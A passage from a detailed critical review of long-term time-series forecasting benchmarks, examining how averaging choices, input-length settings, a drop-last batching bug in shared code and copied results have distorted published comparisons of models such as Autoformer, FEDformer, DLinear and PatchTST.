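| ETTm2 | 336 | 1.334 | 0.339 | 74% |
| Electricity | 336 | 0.280 | 0.231 | 18% |
| Exchange-Rate | 336 | 1.357 | 0.509 | 61% |
| Traffic | 336 | 0.733 | 0.622 | 15% |
| Weather | 336 | 0.455 | 0.359 | 21% |
| ILI | 60 | 4.882 | 2.770 | 43% |

The six percentages add up to 232, so their mean is 38.7%. Three datasets improved by 15% to 21% and three by 43% or more, so none improved by close to 38%. The median is 32%. The printed figures contain small errors. For example, the reduction on Exchange-Rate works out to 62%.

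Averaging the MSEs before calculating the reduction gives a different result. The mean of the six competitors' MSEs is 1.507 and the mean of Autoformer's is 0.805, a reduction of 47%. This figure mostly reflects the influenza dataset, ILI, whose standardised errors are so large that it supplies 54% of the competitors' total and 57% of Autoformer's. Averaging the percentage reductions instead weights each dataset equally, but a dataset on which the competitors did very badly can still raise the overall figure. On ETTm2, Informer's MSE rises from 0.365 at H = 96 to 3.379 at H = 720, and without a naive baseline it is hard to know how much of a 74% reduction to credit to Autoformer.

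The choice of horizon was also favourable. If ILI's four horizons are matched in order with those of the other datasets, the same calculation gives mean reductions of 29%, 34%, 39% and 29%, from the shortest horizon to the longest. The mean over all 24 comparisons is 33%. Autoformer clearly improved on the other models in its table by any of these averages, but the range of 15% to 74% is a better guide to what to expect on a new dataset than the headline figure.

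### FEDformer narrows the field

*FEDformer* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2022), the next widely used model, kept almost all of Autoformer's settings, including the six datasets, the look-back windows and the horizons, and averaged results over five runs. It came from a different group than Informer. The network keeps Autoformer's separation of trend from faster movements, then converts the series into a sum of waves and works on a small random selection of the frequencies. One version uses Fourier transforms and the other uses wavelets.

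The shared protocol made it easy to compare FEDformer with Autoformer, and all 24 Autoformer MSEs in FEDformer's main table match those in the original paper. FEDformer also reports scores at 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps for all four ETT datasets, where Autoformer had used Informer's horizons.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues report an error 14.8% lower than the previous best for multivariate forecasts, and describe FEDformer as best on every dataset at every horizon. For MSE, FEDformer is best throughout only if each comparison uses the better of its two versions, Fourier and wavelet. On its own, the Fourier version has a higher MSE than Autoformer in one of the 24 comparisons, and the wavelet version does in five. The mean reduction in MSE is 8% for the Fourier version, 11% for the wavelet version and 13% for the better of the two. Someone choosing a model in advance would have to pick one version,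 so they could expect a smaller gain than the reported 14.8%.

FEDformer's gain on Electricity is also small compared with the effect of input length. At H = 336, its better version scored 0.212 with L = 96, a little worse than the older Autoformer's 0.200 with L = 192. FEDformer might also have improved with a longer input, but the table only includes results for L = 96.

The list of competitors also shrank. The main comparison in FEDformer includes only Transformers, on the grounds that ARIMA and basic recurrent and convolutional networks had done worse in the Informer and Autoformer papers. That was true of most results, but in the single-channel test on Exchange-Rate at H = 96, the Autoformer paper had reported an MSE of 0.112 for ARIMA and 0.241 for Autoformer. FEDformer's better version scored 0.131 in that test, which was the best result in its own table but worse than ARIMA's.

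### Shared code

*TimesNet* (2022) used the same ranges of horizons as *Autoformer*, 96 to 720 steps and 24 to 60 for ILI. Its first author, Haixu Wu, had also led the work on Autoformer. The network folds a series into a two-dimensional grid according to its main cycles, and the paper tested it on filling gaps, detecting anomalies and classifying series as well as on forecasting.

The *Time Series Library (TSLib)* appeared in February 2023 as an extension of the Autoformer repository, according to the library's README. It offers preprocessed datasets for download, one program that trains and tests any of the included models, and a script for each experiment that sets the dataset, L and H. To test a new model, a researcher adds one file for it and adapts a script. The loader handles the split, the scaling and the windows.

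Shared code probably did more to spread the protocol than any argument for it. Researchers could use the standard settings with almost no work, but had to rerun every competing model if they changed the split or the horizons. Mistakes in the code spread with it, and some turned out to affect published scores.

The library did not make everyone use L = 96. In March 2024 its maintainers noted that papers used inconsistent look-back windows, and they split their forecasting leaderboard into one part for L = 96 and another for models whose input length had been chosen by search. By October 2025 they were writing about researchers' confusion over minor improvements on the standard benchmarks.

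### Four horizons in one row

Four horizons, two error measures and half a dozen or more datasets make a large table, and many later papers print only the mean of the four horizons for each dataset. The mean saves space, but it can hide a reversal. On ETTh1, according to the FEDformer paper, the scores of the wavelet version and of Autoformer were:

| Model | H = 96 | H = 192 | H = 336 | H = 720 | Mean |
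|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer, wavelet version | 0.395 | 0.469 | 0.530 | 0.598 | 0.498 |
| Autoformer | 0.449 | 0.500 | 0.521 | 0.514 | 0.496 |

The means are practically equal, but FEDformer's error is 12% lower at four days and 16% higher at 30 days, so the better choice depends on how far ahead the user needs to forecast.

The mean of four horizons also gives most of its weight to the near future. The score at H = 720 is already an average over steps 1 to 720, and the score at H = 96 covers only steps 1 to 96. The first 96 steps therefore enter all four scores, while step 700 enters one. In the combined mean, the weight of a single step h is

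$$w(h) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{H \ge h} \frac{1}{H}$$

where H runs over 96, 192, 336 and 720. Step 1 has a weight of about 0.0050 and step 700 a weight of about 0.0003, roughly a fourteenth as much. Adding up the weights gives:

| Steps ahead | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| 1 to 96 | 48% |
| 97 to 192 | 23% |
| 193 to 336 | 16% |
| 337 to 720 | 13% |

The first 96 steps therefore carry nearly half the weight in a "long-term" score. Errors usually grow with distance, which gives later steps somewhat more influence, but a model can still do well on this average with only modest skill beyond step 336. A paper that reports the four scores separately lets readers see at which horizons a model has an advantage.

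### The case for a common standard

With the input length L fixed, a difference between two models' results can no longer come from one model receiving more past data. Autoformer's six datasets also covered more domains than Informer's, adding road traffic, exchange rates and disease to electricity and weather.

The tests also need little hardware. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and Autoformer needed only about 3.3 GB for ETTm2 at H = 336. A student with one card can repeat the main results. The data and code are public, so outsiders can check them for errors, which is harder when a company tests a model on its own records.

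Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, who criticise the benchmark, agree that standardisation made results more comparable and evaluation reproducible. They want to keep the benchmark and add other kinds of assessment to it. They object that researchers came to treat small reductions in two averaged errors as the goal of forecasting. A fixed protocol doesn't force anyone to do that, but it makes such reductions very easy to produce and publish.

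## The linear-model challenge and the dispute over input length (2022 to 2025)

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested the leading Transformers against a linear model, little more than a table of weights, that outperformed them. Linear models have been a common baseline since. The result also started a dispute, because the linear models had received three and a half times as much history as the Transformers.

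### A single layer of weights

The plainest of the models, Linear, is a direct linear forecast with one table of weights for all channels. Zeng and colleagues added two variants:

- DLinear takes a moving average over 25 steps as the trend, applies one layer of weights to the trend and another to the remainder, and adds the two forecasts.
- NLinear subtracts the last input value from the whole window, applies the layer, and adds the value back.

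Both variants still produce a weighted sum of the inputs, so they differ from Linear only in which weights training tends to find. NLinear's forecast for h steps ahead is, apart from a constant,

$$\hat{x}_{L+h} = x_L + \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_{h,i}\,(x_i - x_L)$$

When NLinear is written as a single weighted sum of its inputs, the weights add up to exactly 1, so raising every input by 5 units raises the forecast by 5 units. Linear has no such constraint, and its forecasts can be badly wrong when the level of a series changes between the training and test periods. Zeng and colleagues found a clear change of this kind in ETTh2, where Linear's MSE at H = 720 was 0.698 and NLinear's was 0.394.

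They compared the three models with FEDformer, Autoformer, Informer, LogTrans and another Transformer, Pyraformer, on nine datasets at four horizons each. The table shows how far the best linear model's MSE was below that of the best Transformer:

| Dataset | Smallest reduction | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| ILI | 34% | 48% |
| Exchange-Rate | 34% | 46% |
| Traffic | 26% | 30% |
| Electricity | 17% | 27% |
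| Weather | 19% | 23% |
| ETTm1 | 17% | 22% |
| ETTh2 | 14% | 26% |
| ETTm2 | 13% | 18% |
| ETTh1 | 1% | 13% |

Zeng and colleagues describe the improvement as 20% to 50% in most cases. It was at least 20% in 21 of the 36 comparisons and averaged 24%. Taking the best of three linear models slightly favors the linear side, but NLinear alone had a lower MSE than every Transformer in all 36. (This excludes a lower printed MSE for Pyraformer on ILI, which must be a misprint because the MAE beside it exceeds its square root, which is impossible.) On Exchange-Rate, even repeating the last value beat every Transformer.

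The winning models were also tiny. With L = 96 and H = 720, DLinear has about 140,000 parameters and FEDformer 20.7 million.

Zeng and colleagues suspected that Transformers had scored better in earlier papers largely because they forecast directly, while the methods they were compared with forecast step by step. A direct linear model beating direct Transformers shows that attention was unnecessary for scores at this level, but not how much of the earlier gains came from direct forecasting. Measuring that would require also running the same linear model step by step.

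### 336 steps against 96

The main text states that the comparison follows the experimental setting of previous work. An appendix lists L = 336 as the default for the linear models and L = 96 for the Transformers. The text of the version that Zeng and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2023 does not give the linear models' L.

The proposed explanation for the difference is that linear models underfit when the input is short, missing real patterns, while Transformers overfit when it is long, learning noise. If so, giving each kind of model the input length that suits it would compare both at their best.

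Another of their experiments makes a partial check possible. They stripped Informer down in stages until only a linear layer remained, all with L = 96, so the final stage is Linear with the Transformers' input length. These are its MSEs beside those from the main comparison:

| Dataset | H | Linear, L = 96 | Linear, L = 336 | FEDformer, L = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.376 |
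| ETTh1 | 192 | 0.438 | 0.418 | 0.420 |
| ETTh1 | 336 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.459 |
| ETTh1 | 720 | 0.515 | 0.624 | 0.506 |
| Exchange-Rate | 96 | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.148 |
| Exchange-Rate | 192 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.271 |
| Exchange-Rate | 336 | 0.301 | 0.328 | 0.460 |
| Exchange-Rate | 720 | 0.763 | 0.964 | 1.195 |

On ETTh1, FEDformer beats Linear by 2% to 6% at every horizon when both models receive 96 input steps. With the longer input, Linear leads at the two shortest horizons, by 0.001 and 0.002. On Exchange-Rate, Linear wins easily at either input length, and the longer input makes it worse at three of the four horizons. The objection about unequal history therefore holds for ETTh1 but not for Exchange-Rate.

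Input length probably matters more on Electricity and Traffic, because both have weekly cycles. A 96-hour window includes the same hour of the previous week only for forecasts 73 to 168 hours ahead. A window of 168 hours or more includes every hour of the week at least once. When Zeng and colleagues plotted DLinear's trained weights on Traffic, the weights linking hours exactly one, two, three or four weeks apart stood out.

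### Testing many input lengths

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether L = 96 had limited the Transformers' accuracy. They trained the models with twelve input lengths from 24 to 720 at H = 720 on Traffic and Electricity. The appendix extends the test to a short and a long horizon on most of the other datasets. On most datasets, the linear models' errors fell considerably as L grew, while most Transformers' errors fluctuated or rose. On Exchange-Rate, longer inputs didn't help the linear models either, which Zeng and colleagues attributed to noise in financial data.

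Two other experiments suggest that the Transformers made little use of their inputs. In one, the networks forecast the same 720 steps from either the 96 steps just before them or the 96 steps before those. FEDformer's MSE on Traffic rose only from 0.631 to 0.645 with the older input. In the other, Zeng and colleagues shuffled the input steps. On Exchange-Rate, this left FEDformer's error practically unchanged and raised Linear's by 27% on average. On ETTh1, however, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73%, so FEDformer did use the order of the readings when the data had a clear daily pattern.

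These tests answer much of the objection. If the Transformers gained nothing from more history, L = 96 did not handicap them, and the main comparison was reasonable for the models that existed in 2022. But Zeng and colleagues trained the Transformers with their default settings, which may not suit longer windows. For ETTm1 and ETTm2, the tests stopped at L = 288, short of the 336 steps in the main comparison. Contrary to these tests, doubling the input had improved Autoformer's score on Electricity in the Autoformer paper, though the score stayed well behind Linear's.

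None of this shows that Transformers in general cannot use a long history. The tests covered only a handful of designs.

### A Transformer that benefits from long inputs

Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) soon produced a counterexample, PatchTST, in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*. It cuts each channel into overlapping patches of 16 steps, starting 8 steps apart, and attention compares patches instead of single steps. A window of 336 steps becomes 42 patches, which reduces comparisons from 112,896 to 1,764. Training time on Traffic fell from 10,040 seconds to 464. Like the linear models, PatchTST is channel-independent. It also normalizes each input window by its own mean and standard deviation and reverses this in the forecast, for much the same purpose as NLinear's subtraction.

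A case study on Traffic at H = 96 separates the effect of the longer window from that of the patches:

| Model | L | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST without patches | 96 | 0.518 |
| PatchTST without patches, using every fourth step | 380 | 0.447 |
| PatchTST without patches | 336 | 0.397 |
| PatchTST | 336 | 0.367 |
| DLinear | 336 | 0.410 |
| FEDformer | 336 | 0.597 |

The longer window lowered the error by 0.121, and patching lowered it by a further 0.030. The networks in the first two rows both receive 96 values, but those in the second row reach four times as far back. The second network's lower error shows that the span of history matters, not just the number of inputs. With L = 96, the network would have lost badly to DLinear, and a reader might have taken this as further evidence against Transformers. FEDformer's score of 0.597 is no better than its 0.587 at L = 96, which agrees with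 Zeng and colleagues' finding for the older designs.

PatchTST's main results use L = 336 and L = 512. The longer window gives 64 patches, the "64 words" of the title. To avoid underrating the older Transformers, Nie and colleagues reran FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with six input lengths from 24 to 720 and kept the best result for each score. DLinear stayed at L = 336. Compared with the best Transformer results, PatchTST's MSE was 20.2% lower at L = 336 and 21.0% lower at L = 512. Because the older Transformers were scored at their best of six lengths, unequal input length is unlikely to explain this lead. PatchTST's advantage over DLinear was less consistent and came mainly on ILI and the datasets with many channels.

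### The return to 96 steps

A year later, *iTransformer* (Liu et al., 2023) went back to L = 96 for every model in its main comparison, even though its abstract lists better use of windows of any length among the new design's advantages. The abstract also notes that Transformers tend to lose accuracy and need more computation as the window grows. iTransformer treats a channel's whole look-back window as one unit and applies attention between channels. This makes it a channel-mixing model, since each channel's forecast also draws on the others.

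This setting puts PatchTST at a disadvantage, because most of its improvement on Traffic had come from a longer window. A channel-mixing model can partly compensate for missing history, since other channels may carry some of the same information. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* that PatchTST's published results with longer windows were better than those Liu and colleagues reported for iTransformer.

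### How far one model's score can move

Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Mamba or Transformer for Time Series Forecasting?*, published enough detail to show the size of the effect. Their network, MoU, is channel-independent and combines four kinds of layer, including attention and convolution. They tested it with four input lengths. The last column gives the best competitor's score from their main table, which includes the convolutional network ModernTCN:

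| H on ETTh1 | L = 192 | L = 336 | L = 512 | L = 720 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.375 | 0.358 | 0.366 | 0.381 | 0.368 (ModernTCN) |
| 192 | 0.418 | 0.402 | 0.435 | 0.429 | 0.405 (DLinear) |
| 336 | 0.410 | 0.389 | 0.422 | 0.420 | 0.392 (ModernTCN) |
| 720 | 0.488 | 0.440 | 0.461 | 0.477 | 0.448 (PatchTST) |

With L = 336, MoU beats every competitor at all four horizons, but with the other three lengths it beats them all in only one of the twelve combinations of length and horizon. At H = 720, its MSE varies by 0.048 across the four lengths, which is six times its lead over PatchTST. With L = 192 or L = 720, it would have ranked fourth of five models at that horizon, behind DLinear, which has an MSE of 0.472.

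Differences between competing models are usually even smaller than that lead. In the main table, excluding ILI, the two lowest MSEs are within 0.004 of each other in 19 of the 24 combinations of dataset and horizon. The best input length also varies by dataset. MoU did best with 336 steps on ETTh1, mostly with 512 on ETTh2 and with 720 on ETTm2.

Peng and colleagues handled most of this carefully. They ran three of the four competitors with several input lengths and kept the best results. For MoU, they used a single length on each dataset, even where another length gave a lower test error. They say the DLinear scores, copied from Nie and colleagues, were also chosen over several lengths, but on ETTh1 and ETTh2 these scores are identical to Zeng and colleagues' results at L = 336. They also state that MoU's MSE is 17.2% lower than ModernTCN's, but the largest reduction in their table is 10%.

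### Tuning the input length for every model

Abdelmalak and colleagues object to fixing L. They compared ten versions of six models on seven standard datasets, choosing L from 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 separately for every model, dataset and horizon. For each case, a search program tried 20 combinations of L and other settings and selected the one with the lowest validation error. They then trained the model with each selected combination using five random seeds.

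Abdelmalak and colleagues tested each model both with and without the layers that pass information between channels, where possible. Their results reversed those of papers with L = 96, in which channel-mixing models had overtaken PatchTST. PatchTST in its usual channel-independent form had the best average rank, 2.14 out of ten, followed by a channel-independent version of TSMixer, a simple network without attention, at 2.71. DLinear averaged 5.43 and was almost level with PatchTST on ETTh1. Across the standard datasets, they count 21 wins for channel-independent versions and 7 for channel-mixing ones.

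The search tended to select longer windows for channel-independent models than for channel-mixing ones, so a fixed L = 96 puts channel-independent models at a disadvantage. But it often selected about 96 steps for ETTh1 and ETTh2 at the shorter horizons, and more than 336 for ETTm1 and ETTm2, where readings are four times as frequent. At H = 720, it selected longer windows more often for all datasets.

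The reversal is plausible, but this evidence for it has flaws. Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned other settings along with L, so they cannot attribute the change to L alone. They copied some scores for Electricity and Traffic from an earlier paper instead of running the search. On Traffic, PatchTST and the channel-mixing version of TimeMixer, a network without attention, have identical scores at all four horizons, which looks like a copying error. For TimeMixer and iTransformer, the detailed scores do not average to the summary figures.

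### Simulated systems with linked channels

On the standard datasets, a model may have little to gain from combining channels. To test this, Abdelmalak and colleagues simulated six systems in which equations link the variables, including a double pendulum, a model of the cell cycle and the Lorenz equations (a simplified model of moving air). All six are chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly and forecasting far ahead becomes nearly impossible. Each simulation has 60,000 steps, split 7:1:2.

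The clear winner was Crossformer, a Transformer with attention along both time and channels that had done poorly on the standard datasets. Its average rank was 1.5, while DLinear's was 9.83. The MSEs at H = 96 show how large the change was:

| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | Crossformer without channel links | Crossformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.372 | 0.375 | 0.396 | 0.400 |
| ETTh2 | 0.303 | 0.286 | 0.397 | 0.537 |
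| Lorenz | 0.884 | 0.658 | 0.331 | 0.266 |
| Cell cycle | 0.866 | 0.263 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Double pendulum | 0.667 | 0.322 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

Abdelmalak and colleagues conclude that systems with strongly linked channels need channel-mixing models. On the simulated data, versions with channel links had lower error, averaged over the four horizons, in 18 of 24 comparisons, but the benefit was often small. The mean MSE over all six systems and four horizons is 0.642 for PatchTST, 0.504 for Crossformer without channel links and 0.484 for the full Crossformer. Crossformer thus keeps about seven eighths of its lead over PatchTST without channel links. One possible reason is that when variables drive each other, each variable's past already reflects the influence of the others.

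Scaling each input window by its own mean and standard deviation also affects the ranking. PatchTST does this, but the original Crossformer does not. When Abdelmalak and colleagues added this scaling to Crossformer, its MSE fell from 0.537 to 0.322 on ETTh2 at H = 96 but rose from 0.276 to 0.453 on a coupled version of the Lorenz system. So some of the reversal in ranking between real and simulated data comes from preprocessing.

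They also measured the links directly with Granger tests, which check whether one channel's past improves a linear forecast of another channel that already uses that other channel's own past. On ETTh1, 60% of the tests found a link with 30 past steps, but only 7% did with 192. This fits the idea that a long history makes other channels redundant. However, each test used only the first 1,000 steps of a dataset, and fitting many more past values to so little data makes any real link harder to detect. The contrast with the simulations is also less clear than the conclusion implies. With 30 past steps, the average test statistic was higher on Traffic (4.71) than on the Hopfield network (2.86), one of the six simulated systems.

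### What a fixed or a tuned length measures

Fixing L gives every model the same input steps, so the score measures how well each one forecasts from them. This comparison is useful when records are short, as they are for a newly installed meter, or when memory is scarce. However, its outcome may not carry over to other input lengths, as MoU's results on ETTh1 suggest. A short window also favours designs that need little history or can use other channels instead.

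Tuning L for each model compares the models as people would use them. An electricity company with three years of hourly records has no reason to give its model only the last four days. A design that can use a month of data has a real advantage over one that cannot, and a fixed short window hides it. But with a tuned L, the score reflects both the quality of the design and the amount of history it received. To separate the two, researchers need an experiment like Nie and colleagues' case study on Traffic.

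Tuning takes a lot of compute. Ten model versions, seven datasets and four horizons make 280 combinations, so 20 trials for each would take 5,600 training runs before any repeats with new seeds. A search can also miss good settings. On Weather at H = 336, PatchTST's tuned MSE was 0.278 in Abdelmalak and colleagues' results, against 0.245 in Peng and colleagues' table.

The more serious risk is choosing L by its test score. Suppose six input lengths are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.003, about what Abdelmalak and colleagues measured for PatchTST on ETTh1. The lowest of six independent scores will be about 1.27 standard deviations, or 0.004, below the true average. This chance difference is as large as the gap between the two leading models in most rows of Peng and colleagues' table. If a paper chooses L this way only for its new model, that model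 can appear to win without being better.

Choosing L on the validation data removes this bias but may still give a poor length. On ETTh1, the validation data end before the winter that makes up most of the test period, so the chosen length may suit a different season.

Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by publishing every model's scores at several input lengths, as Peng and colleagues did only for MoU. Readers could then compare models at the same L, and also at the length that gives each model its lowest validation error. Testing five lengths takes five times as many training runs as testing one, which adds little compute for DLinear but a considerable amount for a large Transformer on the 862 channels of Traffic.

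## Faults in shared code and copied results (2023 to 2024)

A careful reader can usually find a model's input length in the paper, but other causes of differing scores are harder to spot, such as one line in a data loader or a number copied from an older table. In December 2023, three years after the Informer paper, a researcher noticed that several well-known repositories omitted part of the test data when computing scores.

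### The drop-last setting

To save time, programs score test windows in batches, for example 32 at a time. The number of windows W is rarely a multiple of the batch size B, so the last batch is usually incomplete. A data loader with the drop-last setting switched on discards that batch, which contains

$$d = W - B \left\lfloor \frac{W}{B} \right\rfloor$$

windows, the remainder when W is divided by B.

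The setting does little harm in training, because the loader shuffles the windows before each pass and leaves out different ones each time. In testing, the loader keeps the windows in date order, so it always discards the latest ones. The affected code also used the same batch size for testing as for training, so researchers who changed it to speed up training or improve accuracy also changed the test set.

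The number of lost windows varies a good deal:

| Dataset | H | Test windows | Lost, B = 32 | Lost, B = 128 | Lost, B = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 96 | 2,785 | 1 | 97 | 225 |
| ETTh1 | 336 | 2,545 | 17 | 113 | 497 |
| ETTh1 | 720 | 2,161 | 17 | 113 | 113 |
| ETTm1 | 96 | 11,425 | 1 | 33 | 161 |
| Exchange-Rate | 720 | 798 | 30 | 30 | 286 |
| ILI | 24 | 170 | 10 | 42 | 170 |

ETTm1 loses at most 1.4% of its windows. ILI, the small influenza dataset, loses a quarter of its windows at a batch size of 128, and at 512 none are left to score.

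Dropping the last d windows removes the last d time steps from the score and reduces the weight of the H − 1 steps before them. For ETTh1 at H = 96 with batches of 512, the last 225 hours, more than nine days of February 2018, never count as targets.

The setting kept every batch the same size, which the code needed because it stacked the forecasts from all batches into one array. Switching drop-last off therefore also requires changing the code to join the batches end to end. Averaging the batch scores instead would create a new distortion. For ETTh1 at H = 96 with B = 32, the last batch holds a single window, which would count as much as a full batch of 32.

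### How batch size reversed a ranking

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TFB*, measured the effect on ETTh2. They scored three models with drop-last switched on and varied the batch size. A batch size of 1 drops nothing, so the first column of MSEs is for the complete test set:

| Model | B = 1 | B = 32 | B = 64 | B = 128 | B = 256 | B = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 0.4120 | 0.4084 | 0.4022 | 0.3921 | 0.3825 | 0.3736 |
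| PatchTST | 0.4203 | 0.4138 | 0.3999 | 0.3750 | 0.3561 | 0.3483 |
| DLinear | 0.4874 | 0.4831 | 0.4726 | 0.4539 | 0.4360 | 0.4251 |

All three models' MSEs fall as the batch size grows, by 17% for PatchTST, 13% for DLinear and 9% for FEDformer. FEDformer is 2% better than PatchTST on the complete test set, but PatchTST is better at batch sizes of 64 and above, with a 7% lead at 512.

The scores also show how hard the missing windows were. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the setting with H = 336, where the test set has 2,545 windows and a batch size of 128 drops 113. If the scores are for that horizon, and only the test batches changed, PatchTST's mean error on the dropped windows was

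$$\frac{2545 \times 0.4203 - 2432 \times 0.3750}{113} \approx 1.40$$

The same calculation gives 1.21 for DLinear and 0.84 for FEDformer. PatchTST's error was almost four times as high on the last 113 windows as on the rest, while FEDformer's was about twice as high. The forecasts for those 113 windows cover 2 to 20 February 2018, which includes Chinese New Year. The holiday may explain the jump in error, though an unrelated change at the electrical transformer would look the same in these figures.

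Drop-last can make a model's results look worse as well as better. It would raise the measured error on a dataset whose last weeks are easy to forecast. The effect also depends on the model, so no fixed correction can be applied to the results in a published table.

### Which repositories had the fault

Luke Nicholas Darlow of the University of Edinburgh discovered the fault on 25 December 2023, according to *影响6个时序Baselines模型的代码Bug*, a Chinese blog post about a bug in six baseline models. The post lists the six as Informer, Autoformer, FEDformer, DLinear, PatchTST and FiLM. Qiu and colleagues also name MICN, a convolutional network. The fault began in the Informer code, and later projects inherited it.

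The list originally included TimesNet and iTransformer too, but their forecasts were unaffected. Their loaders had drop-last switched on but loaded test windows one at a time, so the last batch was never incomplete. The setting alone therefore doesn't prove that a score is wrong, because the effect also depends on the test batch size.

The developers of FITS, a small forecasting model, corrected their own code and published instructions for fixing other projects' code. Each project had its own copy of the loader, so a correction in one did not reach the others. News of the fault also spread slowly. The blog post's author, who had recently started working on time series, learned of it only later, while reading the FITS code.

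Corrected code scores every model on the same windows, whatever the batch size. Published tables still contain the old scores, however, and comparing new scores with them can penalise researchers who test on every window. Suppose a new model has an MSE of 0.40 on all the ETTh2 windows in the experiment above, which is better than PatchTST's 0.4203 on the same windows. If the new model's developers copy a PatchTST score from a run with batches of 128, they will compare 0.40 with 0.3750, and their model will appear 7% worse.

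Hugging Face also had to correct the validation and test sets of ETTm1 and ETTm2 in its own version of the data, which took a two-line change to the loader. Such mistakes are easy to miss because a program with the wrong split still runs and produces a plausible score.

### TFB's rules for a fair comparison

TFB (Time series Forecasting Benchmark) is an attempt to run all methods through one program. It has 25 multivariate datasets from 10 domains and 8,068 single series. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 methods on the multivariate datasets and at least 21 on the single series. The methods include classical statistical methods, general machine learning methods and neural networks.

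Several rules address the problems described so far:

- Every dataset has a fixed chronological split, either 7:1:2 or 6:2:2.
- TFB does not drop the last batch in testing. In TFB's *Source code for ts_benchmark.baselines.utils*, the function that supplies data to the models takes drop-last as an explicit argument, so the choice is visible wherever a program calls it.
- On the longer datasets, Qiu and colleagues tried input lengths of 96, 336 and 512. On short ones such as ILI, they tried 36 and 104.
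- The program normalises the data in one standard way, offers eight error measures and logs the settings of each run.

TFB also removes the ambiguity in the 6:2:2 ETT split by listing ETTh1 and ETTh2 with only the 14,400 rows that the Informer code uses.

Qiu and colleagues complain of a "stereotype bias" against traditional methods, which the papers on recent networks had mostly left out. They support this with errors on three datasets:

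| Dataset | Vector autoregression | Linear regression | PatchTST | NLinear | FEDformer | Crossformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ (shares) | 0.462 | 0.616 | 0.567 | 0.522 | 0.547 | 0.745 |
| Wind (energy) | 0.620 | 0.583 | 0.652 | 0.640 | 0.697 | 0.590 |
| ILI (influenza) | 1.012 | 4.856 | 0.835 | 0.919 | 1.020 | 1.096 |

Vector autoregression, which forecasts each channel as a linear function of the recent past of all channels, performed best on NASDAQ, and ordinary linear regression performed best on Wind. But linear regression's error on ILI was almost six times PatchTST's, so it would be a risky default.

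TFB gives statistical methods an advantage by refitting them on newer data as the test moves forward, while the neural networks and general machine-learning methods keep their original parameters. Qiu and colleagues justify this by the computation needed to retrain large models. But the refitting may account for some of vector autoregression's lead on NASDAQ, since share prices can change a good deal between the training period and the end of the test. Linear regression did not have this advantage on Wind, because TFB classes it as machine learning.

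### Results carried from paper to paper

Shared code can only standardise the results that researchers produce with it, and many tables also contain scores copied from earlier papers. In the main table of Zeng and colleagues, only the linear models, Pyraformer and the naive baseline are new runs. The scores for FEDformer, Autoformer, Informer and LogTrans come from the FEDformer paper, which had copied many scores from the Autoformer paper. For example, Informer's MSE of 3.379 on ETTm2 at H = 720 appeared in the Autoformer paper in 2021, then in the FEDformer paper, and then in Zeng and colleagues' table. A reader who finds the same number in all three papers may think that three groups confirmed it, when there was only one experiment.

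Copying published results is defensible because it saves a lot of computing and because a model's own developers have every reason to tune it well. A rival who reruns the model may put in less effort and report a worse score. But a copied result also depends on the conditions under which it was produced, including the input length, the batch size and any faults in the code. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that results for the same model vary between papers and that many comparisons rely on earlier studies with different tuning. They see this as a reason to doubt that each new design is better than the last.

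The original scores can also change. Zhou and colleagues updated all their Informer results in March 2021, and some of DLinear's scores shifted slightly when its scripts changed in August 2022. A paper that cites either model without giving a version may therefore quote a score that the current code does not produce.

Input length (L) is the easiest condition to match. The maintainers of the *Time Series Library* recommend the TimeMixer paper as an example because it reports results both with a fixed L and with one chosen by search. Later researchers can copy the scores that match their own setup.

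### Two scores for the same model

Rerunning a model can give a very different score from the copied one, even within a single paper. Zeng and colleagues give Informer's MSE on ETTh1 at H = 720 as 1.181 in their main table and as 2.720 in their test of shuffled inputs. The second figure is the average of five runs with the inputs in their normal order, so shuffling is not the cause. The other horizons and Exchange-Rate differ as well:

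| Dataset | H | Main table, copied | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.865 | 0.974 |
| ETTh1 | 192 | 1.008 | 1.233 |
| ETTh1 | 336 | 1.107 | 1.693 |
| ETTh1 | 720 | 1.181 | 2.720 |
| Exchange-Rate | 96 | 0.847 | 0.952 |
| Exchange-Rate | 192 | 1.204 | 1.012 |
| Exchange-Rate | 336 | 1.672 | 1.177 |
| Exchange-Rate | 720 | 2.478 | 1.198 |

The paper does not explain the difference. Poor tuning in the reruns might explain the higher errors on ETTh1, but not the result on Exchange-Rate at H = 720, where the new error is less than half the copied one. Differences in code, training settings or random seeds could all contribute. The Informer paper reported an error of 1.215 for ETTh1 at H = 720, with a tuned input length.

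The main conclusion holds whichever scores are used, because the linear models beat Informer by a wide margin either way. The argument about attention depends more on which scores are used. Zeng and colleagues simplified Informer in stages, first replacing its attention layers with linear ones, and compared the result with Informer scores identical to the copied ones. On Exchange-Rate at H = 720, the replacement appears to lower the MSE from 2.478 to 2.102, but measured against the five-run average of 1.198, it raises the MSE by 75%. The result also reverses at H = 336. On ETTh1, however, the reruns strengthen the case against attention.

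Reruns can also change the ranking when scores are closer. On ETTh1 at H = 720, FEDformer's copied MSE is 0.506 and DLinear's is 0.472. FEDformer averaged 0.468 in the five reruns, slightly better than DLinear but still worse than NLinear's 0.440.

### Five minutes or fifteen

Dataset descriptions can also contain errors. ETTm1 and ETTm2 have a reading every 15 minutes, the interval given by Hugging Face and by Qiu and colleagues, but Zeng and colleagues' dataset table lists 5 minutes.

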